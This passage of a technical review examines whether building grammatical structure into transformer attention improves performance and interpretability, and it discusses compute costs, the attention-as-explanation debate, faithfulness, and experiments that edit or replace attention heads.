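The claim about training data is plausible but harder to confirm. Lappin cites no experiment that varies the amount of data. The shrinking gap on BLiMP and the difference between BERT and RoBERTa in the parsing experiment both fit the claim. Nandi and colleagues' result also fits, since a penalty based on trees let a model learn more grammar from half the text than an ordinary model learned from all of it. But the models compared differed in size, data or both. A proper test would train plain, bracketed and pause models of one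 size on increasing amounts of the same text, then repeat this at other sizes.

The gated branch described in the previous section is a partial exception, because it improved BLiMP scores in larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. However, there was no control to show whether the improvement came from the trees or from the additional parameters.

Lappin suggests that neural networks may be unable to integrate symbols easily because they represent regularities in a different form. The experiments with human-annotated trees count against this, since the networks could use accurate structure. BERT improved markedly at role labeling when the trees were right, and GPT-2 predicted words much better when it had an accurate graph. A simpler explanation for the small gains is that a parser's output mostly repeats information a trained model already has, and adds mistakes. Sachan and colleagues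 reached much the same conclusion about redundancy.

Lappin also called for wider comparisons with state-of-the-art transformers. Wang and colleagues make wider comparisons, but a model with 1 billion parameters is far from the state of the art in 2026.

### The costs of grammar

Most of the papers report their performance gains more carefully than the extra work those gains require, which includes parsing. Wang and colleagues had to parse about 100 billion tokens of text to train the largest bracketed models. For their multiple-choice tests, they also had to parse every question, every worked example in the prompt and every possible answer.

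Ordinary brackets lengthened the web text from 100 billion tokens to about 233 billion. Computation outside attention grows in proportion to the length, and computation for attention within a passage grows faster. A developer could use the same computing power to train a plain model on more than twice as much text. Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison, which is more relevant to anyone building a model than the comparison with pauses.

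Special masks also slow models down because they rule out some of the fastest software, such as FlashAttention, which works well for ordinary left-to-right attention and computes it in small blocks without storing the whole table of scores. Using an earlier version of their code, Wang and colleagues measured the speed of two 100-million-parameter models. The one with ordinary attention processed 62,175 tokens per second, and the one with a structural mask processed 37,975. More than two thirds of the masked model's tokens were brackets, so it processed text at about a fifth of the plain model's speed. Mixing different masks within a layer was about 18 times slower than ordinary attention. Newer code may narrow these gaps.

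Generating text is slower still, because the model has to write the brackets and compare alternative parses. Zhao and colleagues measured the time per token of text, keeping only two parses at a time:

| Model | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 5.6 |
| Fastest design with composition | 26.1 |
| Brackets, ordinary attention | 50.9 |
| Composition, parts hidden | 84.1 |

The fastest design uses binary trees and a small separate network that combines the two parts of each phrase. It needs no opening brackets or special mask, and it scored well on SG (80.1). It still takes almost five times as long as the plain model.

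Methods that use trees only in training don't need a parser during generation, but they still need one for the training text. Most experiments in this area are in English, which has large treebanks and accurate parsers. When Glavaš and Vulić trained the same multilingual model to parse several languages, it found the correct head word for 91.5% of words in English but only 75.5% in Turkish. Injected grammar should help most in languages with little text to learn from, but those languages often lack the treebanks needed to train a good parser.

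## Why injected grammar might make a model easier to interpret, and the objections

Injected grammar brings small gains on ordinary tasks and makes models slower, so much of the argument for it depends on interpretability. Researchers use "interpretability" for several different properties, and a model with injected grammar can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Suppose a BERT-style model has to fill the gap in *The keys to the cabinet ___* with either *rattle* or *rattles*. It chooses *rattle*, and one attention head at the gap puts 0.9 of its attention on *keys*. Someone who calls this model interpretable could mean any of four things:

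- **The attention pattern is readable.** A person can see which word the head attends to.
- **The pattern supports a plausible explanation.** "The model chose a plural verb because the subject is plural" sounds right to anyone who knows English.
- **That explanation is faithful.** The model did choose the verb because of its subject, and not because *rattle* is the more common word, for example.
- **A person can change the state with a predictable effect.** Moving the head's attention from *keys* to *cabinet* makes the model switch to *rattles*.

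*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) centers on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

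An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. They conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

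This warning matters for injected grammar because such grammar matches how linguists already describe sentences. If a designer trains a head to attend from verbs to their subjects, its attention will look sensible whether or not the rest of the model uses that head.

### The argument for injected grammar

Papers on hybrids rarely spell out why grammar should make a model interpretable. The argument needs three premises:

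1. The injected structure has a known meaning.
2. The model's computation depends on that structure.
3. The dependence accounts for the behaviour that someone wants to explain.

If all three are true, we can explain the model's behaviour by reading the structure. Designing a model to be interpretable does not guarantee any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation, and they note that researchers once made this claim about attention itself.

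The premise about meaning is the easiest to defend. Annotation guidelines define what tags and dependency links mean, while people have to guess what the heads of an ordinary transformer represent. The premise fails for trees that a model induces itself, because these differ from one training run to the next. It is only partly true of a head trained to follow a parse, because the head's attention may differ from the parse on a particular sentence.

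Even a correct subject link from the verb to *keys* shows only where the head gets its information, not what that information is. The head may be using the noun's number, its topic, or something that the vector at *keys* picked up from other words.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

An older dispute about ordinary attention raises a problem for the premise that the model depends on the injected structure. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models simpler than transformers, in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention step then combines the word vectors into one vector for the prediction.

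Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with another measure of a word's importance, how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.1 for newsgroup posts. It rose to about 0.65 on both when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch because it mixes information from all the words into every vector. Transformers also mix information between words, so the same concern applies to them.

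Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text and found that the prediction often barely changed. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention emphasised *waste* and the replacement emphasised *was*, but the prediction was the same. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so a picture that highlights *waste* is misleading. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot.

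Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. They also argue that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, and that attention only has to provide one.

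Their first experiment gave every word equal attention. This hardly reduced accuracy on two news tasks, so those tasks can't show whether attention explains anything. They also trained eight models from different random starting points, and the attention on records of patients without diabetes varied a good deal between them. This makes the replacement attention patterns that Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

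They then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. With $\hat y$ for predictions, α for attention weights, and subscripts a and b for the new and original models, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, and KL measures the difference between the attention weights, so training makes TVD small and KL large. On film reviews, one model trained this way had an F1 of 90.6, compared with 90.2 for the original, although its attention was very different.

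The last experiment tested whether the original attention was nevertheless better. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed attention weights from the other models. These are the F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Film sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 40.4 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 81.2 |
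| Learned by the classifier itself | 69.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 81.7 |
| From the original model | 75.3 | 93.1 | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| From the imitating model | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.0 | 59.2 |

The original weights helped the classifier more than the weights it learned, so they contain information about which words matter. The imitating model's weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. The diabetes comparison is somewhat unfair because training had pushed the imitating model so far from the original attention that its F1 was only 69.0, compared with 77.5 for the original.

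The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that models can make the same predictions with different attention, but deny that this makes the learned attention arbitrary. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate hasn't settled whether attention is interpretable. The experiments support the claim that attention weights are informative about which words matter in general, but they don't show that a large weight on *keys* caused a particular prediction.

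Jain and Wallace are more hopeful about designs similar to the ones in this report. They see promise in tying attention to explanations written by people, or in making a model select a few words and ignore the rest. In a transformer, though, other tokens can still carry information from an ignored word.

### A grammatical bias that moved attention but not behaviour

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran a test closer to the hybrids. They added a soft bias of up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of four trained left-to-right transformers. Other research had suggested that these tokens help a model use the preceding text.

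With the largest bias, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did better at short distances and worse at long ones, with almost no net effect. A larger Llama model got worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran that test only twice.

Inserting new commas worked better. In GPT-2, commas placed roughly at clause boundaries harmed predictions 80 tokens later about a quarter as much as random words did. The comparison is imperfect because the random words also went into random positions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what the model computes in their vectors rather than how much attention they receive. This fits the earlier finding that brackets and pause tokens often help a model more than special masks do.

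The study shows that people could not predict the effect of attention from the grammatical role of the tokens. It does not show that attention has no effect, since some of the changes in OPT were significant. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. None of the models had trained with the bias, and a hybrid that did might come to depend on it.

### One task, many attention patterns

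Even if a model depends on its attention, the attention pattern may not reveal what the model is doing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied strings of nested brackets, where a closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched open bracket. The textbook method keeps the unmatched open brackets on a stack. A head that worked this way would attend to the last unmatched open bracket, and a person could read the algorithm from the pattern.

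Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task without any such pattern. They assumed that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, the model can then be right at every length only if each matched pair cancels out in the second layer:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}v_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}v_{\text{close}}=0$$

Here s is a bracket's attention score and v is its value vector, without the component that a normalization step removes. The equation does not require the last unmatched bracket to get the most attention, and it can hold even when every bracket has the same score.

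If a model attends equally to all three brackets in the string `[()`, and the value vector of the closing round bracket is the negative of the opening one's, the two cancel and only the square bracket is left in the sum. The next part of the layer can then compute that a closing square bracket may follow. The model thus solves the task with a flat attention pattern. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed this way were more than 99% accurate.

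Ordinary training did not favour the readable solution either. Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random starting points and measured how much their attention patterns differed on one string. All the trained models had at least 97% accuracy. Two runs differed by an average of 2.20 for models with information about word position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

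Fixing the first layer's output to a simple code for the type and depth of each bracket reduced the difference to 0.24. This is encouraging for injected grammar, because supplying the structure made separate runs find similar solutions. But the patterns still changed with the learning rate and with the way the code represented depth, and most of them did not look like a stack, so models with similar solutions can still be hard to interpret.

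Readable attention patterns can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy a string of brackets, which it did with more than 96% accuracy. In one layer, the model attended to closing brackets, a clear pattern that has nothing to do with copying. The model did not need attention for this task, because a transformer also passes each token's own vector directly from layer to layer.

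Wen and colleagues' result rules out inferring a model's algorithm from its attention pattern alone. They do not claim that readable patterns never matter, and they accept that researchers can work out what a model does by studying the whole network. They studied strings of brackets, which are much simpler than English.

Tests of dependence can also understate a head's importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two heads do the same job, switching off either one changes little, although the model needs at least one of them. A hybrid might have a head trained on the parse and an unconstrained head that learned the same relation. Switching off the parse-trained head would then make it look unimportant, while a person watching only that head would miss the other head's contribution.

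### Lappin's objection

Lappin doubts that models with injected grammar are any more transparent than ordinary ones. They still compute their vectors with non-linear functions such as softmax and ReLU, so in most cases they remain non-compositional, meaning that nobody can understand the parts separately and then combine them to get the output.

A model can use non-linear functions and still be transparent. Decision trees are non-linear, and Kadem and Zheng use them as an example of a transparent model. The neural part of a federative hybrid, the kind Lappin prefers, is as non-linear as an injected model. The hybrid's separate symbolic part helps with interpretation because a person can read it.

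The objection is more convincing when it concerns how much unlabelled computation follows the injected grammar. In Transformer Grammars, for instance, the tree determines which words form a phrase, but 16 layers of learned computation determine what the phrase's vector contains. A person can read the tree but not the vector. The tree keeps its meaning, but it can account for only so much of the model's behaviour.

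### Yang's case for readable checkpoints

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes the best case for building readable structure into a model. Most current methods explain a model from outside, after training. Yang argues that these methods cannot replace the ability to inspect and correct a computation before it produces an output, especially when that output is an irreversible action.

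Yang calls the alternative generative interpretability. A model has this property if its computation passes through checkpoints that meet two conditions:

- They are natively readable, meaning that people can understand them without a separate tool to decode them.
- They are open to intervention by construction, meaning that the later computation depends on them, so a change to a checkpoint carries through to what follows.

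Yang's own example is a loop of neural and symbolic modules, not grammar inside attention. In one illustration, a system handles refund requests, and the company can check and correct the refund amount before the system acts on it. Another is NLProlog, which answers questions through a series of readable proof steps. Within each step, however, a neural network judges how similar two terms are, and that part is opaque.

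Yang wants several checkpoints, because a single one can't show which step of a long computation went wrong. Yang allows the computation between checkpoints to be opaque, which partly answers Lappin. A neural network can represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so giving each dimension a single meaning to make the whole model readable would sacrifice most of that capacity.

Here are Yang's two conditions applied to three kinds of hybrid that Yang does not discuss:

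| Hybrid | Natively readable? | Open to intervention by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech mask | Yes, the tags have standard meanings | Partly, because information can take other routes |
| Head trained on a parse | As far as its attention matches the parse | Partly, because other heads may carry the same information |
| Parse predicted during generation | Yes, if the model learned from a parser's trees | Mostly, because the model computes later words from the parse so far |

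The part-of-speech mask is easy to read, but a separate tagger produces it before the model runs, so it reveals nothing about what the model has worked out. A person can edit the mask by changing the tags. Under Pratyush's hard rules, relabelling *cabinet* as an adjective would stop *rattle* from attending to it. But the tags don't show what the model will then predict.

A head trained on grammar comes closer to being a point that grammatical information must pass through, particularly in Strubell and colleagues' design, where later layers learned to rely on that head. In Yoshida and colleagues' design, the rest of the model doesn't have to use the constrained head.

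A parse predicted during generation fits Yang's conditions best. The model predicts brackets or links one at a time, so a person can intervene at many points. Suppose the model has written *The keys to the cabinet* and closed only the smallest phrase, *the cabinet*. If a person also closes the larger phrases around it, up to the whole subject, a verb should become more likely as the next word. This prediction follows from what the brackets mean, and an experiment can test it.

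One difficulty is that Yang counts the generation of each token as a separate computation. Text that a model writes along the way, such as a chatbot's reasoning steps, is therefore output, which Yang considers too weak to serve as a checkpoint. Brackets are also tokens, so on a strict reading they fail too, and they qualify only if generating the whole sentence counts as one computation. They have one advantage over written reasoning steps, which is that in Transformer Grammars they determine which earlier tokens the model may attend to.

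The second condition is also weaker than it sounds. Every vector inside an ordinary transformer is open to intervention, since changing it changes the input to the next layer. Training can also leave a checkpoint with almost no influence, for example by closing the gates on a side branch that reads a parse. The architecture can guarantee a connection, but showing that a change has the expected effect requires an experiment on the trained model, and Yang presents an argument without such an experiment.

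### When the parse is right and the answer is wrong

Suppose a model reads *The keys to the steel cabinet are brass* and has to say whether a magnet will pick up the keys. A magnet attracts most steel but not brass, so the right answer is no. The model says yes. It could have gone wrong in two quite different ways:

- It linked *steel* to *keys* instead of *cabinet*, so it treated the keys as steel.
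- It linked every word correctly but treated brass as magnetic.

A visible parse can help to separate these cases. If the parse wrongly makes *steel* depend on *keys*, an investigator can correct the link and ask the model again. If the answer changed from yes to no, that would be good evidence that the bad parse caused the mistake. If the parse was already correct, a head may attend perfectly from *brass* to *keys*, but the error is in what the model has learned about brass, which isn't recorded in any tag or tree.

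A correct parse doesn't prove that the mistake came from world knowledge, either. The model may not have used the parse, and may have picked up *steel* through another head. To check, the investigator could replace *steel* with *wooden* and see whether the answer changes.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case in which average attention weights do not show whether a model succeeds or fails. The model was instructed not to use a particular word. When it was otherwise very likely to say the word, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 if the model obeyed and 0.011 if it did not. The words *Do not* received 0.006 in both cases.

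What a parse can explain depends on the behaviour in question:

| Behaviour | What the grammar supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing *rattle* over *rattles* | *Keys* is the subject | How the model detects the plural and produces the matching verb |
| Saying who chased whom in *The dog was chased by the cat* | The cat did the chasing | Whether the sentence is true |
| Saying what *they* refers to in *The keys didn't fit the locks because they were too big* | *They* is the subject of *were* | That big keys, not big locks, would cause the problem |
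| Saying whether a magnet will pick up brass keys | *Brass* describes the keys | That brass is not magnetic |

Even for agreement, where grammar helps most, the parse is only part of the explanation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a strict standard under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. A link from the verb to *keys* covers only the middle of that path. Many researchers accept less, and for some purposes it is enough to know that the model picked the right noun. But the link is even a partial explanation only if changing it changes the verb the model produces.

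## Experiments on whether structured attention is easier to interpret

Papers on hybrid models often present an internal number, such as the value of a gate, as an indication of how the model uses grammar. Few change that number and check whether the output changes. Most experiments that do make such changes use models that receive no parse when they run, so their results are only indirect evidence about hybrids.

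### Gate values and expert scores

In *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, Gao, Wang and Ding call the gate on each head an "interpretable control signal". They take a value near 1 to mean that the head updates strongly based on the parse, and a value near 0 to mean that it ignores the parse. They report no gate values for any sentence, so readers can't check whether the values look sensible. Removing the gate lowered the model's scores, which shows that gating helps but doesn't establish what a particular value means.

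The size of a head's update is its gate multiplied by the length of its output. A head with a gate of 0.3 and an output of length 2 therefore contributes a larger update (0.6) than a head with a gate of 0.9 and an output of length 0.1 (0.09).

One test of the interpretation would be to switch off the heads with the highest gates, then separately the same number with the lowest, and compare how far the model's answer shifts in each case. Another would be to replace a correct parse with a wrong one, which should lower the gate's value if the gate measures confidence in the parse. Only gates above the first layer could respond, because the tree is not a direct input to the gates.

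Li and colleagues similarly treat an expert's learned score as its contribution to a layer. They offer more evidence by showing which experts were selected in each layer for eight tasks. BERT and RoBERTa used the same experts on five of the eight, so the scores are not just noise. DeBERTaV3 used trees and semantic graphs more often, and never used the chain of neighbouring words in its top layer. Li and colleagues think this is because DeBERTaV3 already encodes word positions in every layer. Semantic graphs were selected least often overall, perhaps because the experts are not given the labels on the links.

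These are reasonable guesses, but a score can't explain a single prediction because it is the same for every sentence in a task. The scores also come from the preliminary model, since the final model has only one expert per layer and so has no experts to compare. Researchers could test whether a winning syntax expert contributes grammatical information by shuffling the links in its trees, retraining, and checking whether accuracy falls.

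### Switching off heads that look up a rule

Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, found attention heads that seemed to serve a grammatical function and then blocked them. They began by training T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, to rewrite sentences according to rules. Each rule pairs a dependency relation with one of 14 operations. For *Mary saw a cat*, reversing the object relation gives *a cat Mary saw*, and bracketing it gives *Mary saw ( obj a cat )*.

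The rules go in front of the sentence as a row of vectors, one per rule. The model isn't given the parse, so it has to infer which word is the object. A parser is needed only to make the training data, about 4.2 million examples. The extra training improved results on real tasks with little data. After fine-tuning on 100 examples of turning active sentences into passive ones, the model's output was exactly right 57.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for ordinary T5 and 45.0% for a T5 trained to write out dependency trees.

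To apply a rule, the model has to connect each word with the rule for its relation. Lindemann and colleagues looked for heads that do this. For objects, for example, they considered the cases in which a head updates an object and puts at least half its attention on one position. If that position held the rule for objects in more than 70% of these cases, they called the head a look-up head for objects. Many relations had several such heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. The relation between an adjective and its noun had seven.

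Lindemann and colleagues then blocked the look-up heads' attention to the rules, without affecting anything else the heads do, and measured accuracy on sentences with a single rule. Accuracy fell for many relations, but hardly changed when they blocked the same number of random heads or of look-up heads for other relations. For punctuation, adverbial clauses, and nouns that modify other nouns, as *cabinet* modifies *keys* in the running example, blocking the relation's own look-up heads made no difference. They suggest that more of the network is involved in processing these relations. Heads that missed the 70% threshold may do some of this processing, in which case a person who watched only the look-up heads would miss part of the computation.

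The look-up heads kept their role after further training. Lindemann and colleagues made ten new rewriting tasks with five rules each and fine-tuned the model on them, giving it five trainable vectors in place of the rules. Blocking the look-up heads for the relations involved lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, while blocking random look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. The researchers also recovered the rules by finding the known rule closest to each trained vector, with an F1 of about 77 against the true rules.

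On real tasks, blocking all the look-up heads hurt performance more than blocking random heads when the model turned sentences passive or emphasised an adjective. When the model emphasised a verb, blocking the look-up heads had no more effect than blocking random heads. This was also the task on which the extra training had not helped.

This is good evidence that many of the heads do what their attention suggests. But the part of the model that writes the output still has to apply the rule, and Lindemann and colleagues did not study how it does so. A more demanding test would redirect a head instead of blocking it. If a head were made to attend to the subject rule while updating an object, the model should apply the subject rule to that object. The heads are easy to interpret partly because the training task gave them labelled rules to attend to, which ordinary text lacks.

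### Promoting and suppressing syntactic attention

Readable attention might come at the expense of general quality. The most direct test of this is in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, in which Chen and colleagues trained BERT from scratch while pushing its attention towards the parse or away from it. In ordinary training, the match between attention heads and dependency links jumps abruptly after about 20,000 steps. Scores on BLiMP rise soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues changed this process with an extra term in the loss:

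$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{links}}\Big(\max_{h}A^{(h)}_{ij}+\max_{h}A^{(h)}_{ji}\Big)$$

For each dependency link, the term takes the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives the link in each direction. A negative λ rewards these weights and a positive λ penalises them. The results after 100,000 steps are averages over three runs. The loss measures how badly the model predicts hidden words, and GLUE is the collection of language-understanding tasks described earlier.

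| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |

Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar, and it lowered the GLUE score by 15 points. Suppressing it hurt everything, including grammar. BERT therefore seems to need some syntactic attention to learn grammar, but forcing more than the model would develop by itself substantially hurts performance.

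The harm to the model may depend on how the developer applies the pressure. Yoshida et al. and Nandi et al. constrained only one or two heads, and SG scores improved with little change in perplexity. Chen et al. rewarded attention to every link, in whichever head was strongest, so the pressure could reach any part of the network. They reported results for only one strength of reward, and a weaker one might have done less harm.

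Suppression may also do harm for a reason other than grammar. Most dependency links connect words that are close together, so penalising attention along these links also discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed model, the nearest words did lose their usual share of attention. Penalising attention between equally close words that have no link would show how much of the drop on BLiMP is due to syntax.

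Brief suppression gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, and Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies early on. They also suggest that structures simple enough for people to understand may hold a model back. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference in loss is 0.02 and was no longer significant after longer training. Timing mattered more, and models did worst when the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, just as an alternative strategy was forming. After long suppression, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

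Across 25 finished copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, however, the match between attention and parses did not predict either BLiMP grammar scores or loss. Chen and colleagues think that models eventually find other ways to represent some of the same grammar.

### Replacing heads with Python programs

Someone who understands an attention head should be able to write a rule for where it attends. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write such rules as Python code, then replaced the heads with that code. They studied BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3B, none of which has injected grammar.

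The procedure has four steps:

1. Record a head's attention weights on texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.
2. Give a summary of the largest weights to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights. The function can call standard language tools, including the spaCy parser.
3. Show the language model where its function did best and worst, let it revise the function once, and keep the better version.
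4. Compare every head with all the programs written for the same model, and choose the one that fits best.

The whole library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, and cost about $150 to produce. The score for a program is the overlap between its table $\hat A$ and the head's real table A:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

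The head at the beginning of this report's running example gives *keys* a weight of 0.52 when it updates *rattle*. A program that puts all the attention on the subject picks the right word but gets an overlap of only 0.35 for that row, because the head spreads the rest of its attention over other words. A head that gives 0.95 to the first token is much easier to match, and the program "attend to the first token" gets an overlap of 0.90.

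The best programs had a mean overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives lower figures for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). An overlap of 70% means that the program puts about 82% of the attention where the head does. BERT was the hardest to match, perhaps because its heads can attend in both directions.

For almost every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. TinyLlama's programs had a mean overlap of only 28% with the heads they were meant to describe. The procedure therefore works more by building a library of common patterns and searching it than by explaining each head. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token dominate the early layers, and programs based on syntax are more common in the middle ones.

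A good match doesn't show that the program captures what the head does for the model, so Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs' output while the model ran. They began with the best-matched heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average across the three left-to-right models. They compared this with two other changes to the same heads:

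- Using a program from the wrong category, such as a positional program for a syntactic head, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once they had replaced 5% to 10% of the heads. The categories overlap, so the programs were not always as wrong as intended.
- Deleting the heads did more damage than replacing them with programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

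In TinyLlama, many of the heads that are easiest to match with a program attend mostly to the first token, much as BERT's heads attend to an end marker when they aren't contributing anything. The model hardly needs these heads, so replacing them successfully is weak evidence that the program explains anything. The heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced later provide stronger evidence, because replacing them with programs worked better than deleting them.

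The same problem affects the results on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations, and cause and effect. Hayes and colleagues could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads preserved accuracy nearly as well until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a loss of several points could be hard to tell from chance. Serious damage does lower the scores, at least in the largest model. With wrong-category programs in a quarter of its heads, Llama-3B scored 27.7% on HellaSwag and 48.3% on a test of physical common sense, about the same as guessing.

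Even a perfect program would replace only a head's attention weights, not its value vectors. The perplexity figures may also be slightly too good, because each program receives the whole sentence. If a program calls a parser, later words can influence where the model attends when predicting earlier ones.

A model whose heads run on such programs is also a hybrid, with symbolic rules added after training instead of before. Hayes and colleagues show that a short rule can already describe many heads in an ordinary transformer, so a hybrid must exceed that baseline to count as easier to interpret. Their method could test whether injected grammar makes attention more readable. If it does, programs should match more of a hybrid's heads than of an ordinary model's, and replacing the heads that the hybrid needs with programs should do less harm.

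### Transformers that convert into programs

Hayes and colleagues' programs are approximations. In the earlier *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict what every part of the network can do so that the trained transformer converts exactly into code. Each token's vector consists of separate named variables, such as the token itself and its position. An attention head reads one variable for the query, one for the key and one for the value. A learned table specifies which key matches each query. The head attends only to the nearest matching token and writes the result to a new variable.

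Training needs gradual changes, so Friedman and colleagues first let the model mix its options, then reduce the mixing until it selects one, as Li and colleagues do with their experts. The finished network converts into a Python program that gives the same output for every input. The program is therefore a faithful explanation of the network by design, and a programmer can step through it with an ordinary debugger.

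With sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens, the method was more than 99% accurate on five of seven tasks, such as reversing a string or checking nested brackets, and 75.7% accurate at finding the most frequent letters. With longer sequences and larger vocabularies, the programs were less accurate than ordinary transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training method, because they could write correct programs by hand that training failed to find.

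They also tried one realistic language task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The program scored an F1 of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data and 66.2 for always choosing a word's most common label. Part of what it learned is easy to follow. For example, it is more likely to label a word as a place if the word before it is a preposition such as *at* or *in*.

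However, a program can be faithful and still be hard to understand. The program that sorts up to eight tokens is about 300 lines long, not counting the parameters of its final classifier, and relies on partial rules. For example, one head looks for a 1 when the current position is near the start of the sequence and for a 4 when it is further along. A person can check what each line does and still not see why the whole program sorts correctly. Friedman and colleagues ask whether larger programs would be easier to understand than a standard network.

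### Editing the parse and testing with people

In a hybrid model, researchers can change a link in the parse and see whether the output changes as the grammar predicts. This experiment is harder with an ordinary model because they first have to find the parse in its vectors.

In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), researchers edited the vectors in one layer until a probe decoded a different parse from them, then ran the rest of the model on the edited vectors. In one example, a model filling in a missing word originally predicted *it* or *they*. After an edit towards one parse it favoured nouns, and after an edit towards another it favoured adverbs such as *suddenly*.

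*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) reports a similar experiment on GPT-2, using sentences that can continue in two ways. After *When the guard left the keys*, for example, the word *rattled* fits only if *the keys* begins a new clause, and *she* fits only if the guard left the keys behind. Editing the parse in GPT-2's vectors had the predicted effect on the probabilities of words that fit just one reading, but not on those of words that fit both or neither. Edits based on other probes did not work as expected. A failed edit is hard to interpret, because the model may not use the parse or the edit may have changed the wrong part of the vector.

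Editing a hybrid's parse would remove the second possibility, but a brief search of research preprints found no study that changed particular links in a hybrid's parse and checked for a particular change in the output. The closest experiments, by Strubell and colleagues and by Gao, Wang and Ding, replace whole trees. Their results suggest that each model depends on its trees, but don't show that a given link has the effect its label implies.

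Dependency Transformer Grammars would allow a precise version of the test. After *The keys to the cabinet*, a researcher could force a left arc in place of the usual right arc, so that *cabinet* rather than *keys* stays visible when the model predicts the verb. If the model uses the parse to choose the verb, it should switch from *rattle* to *rattles*. Changing a link elsewhere in the sentence should not change the verb.

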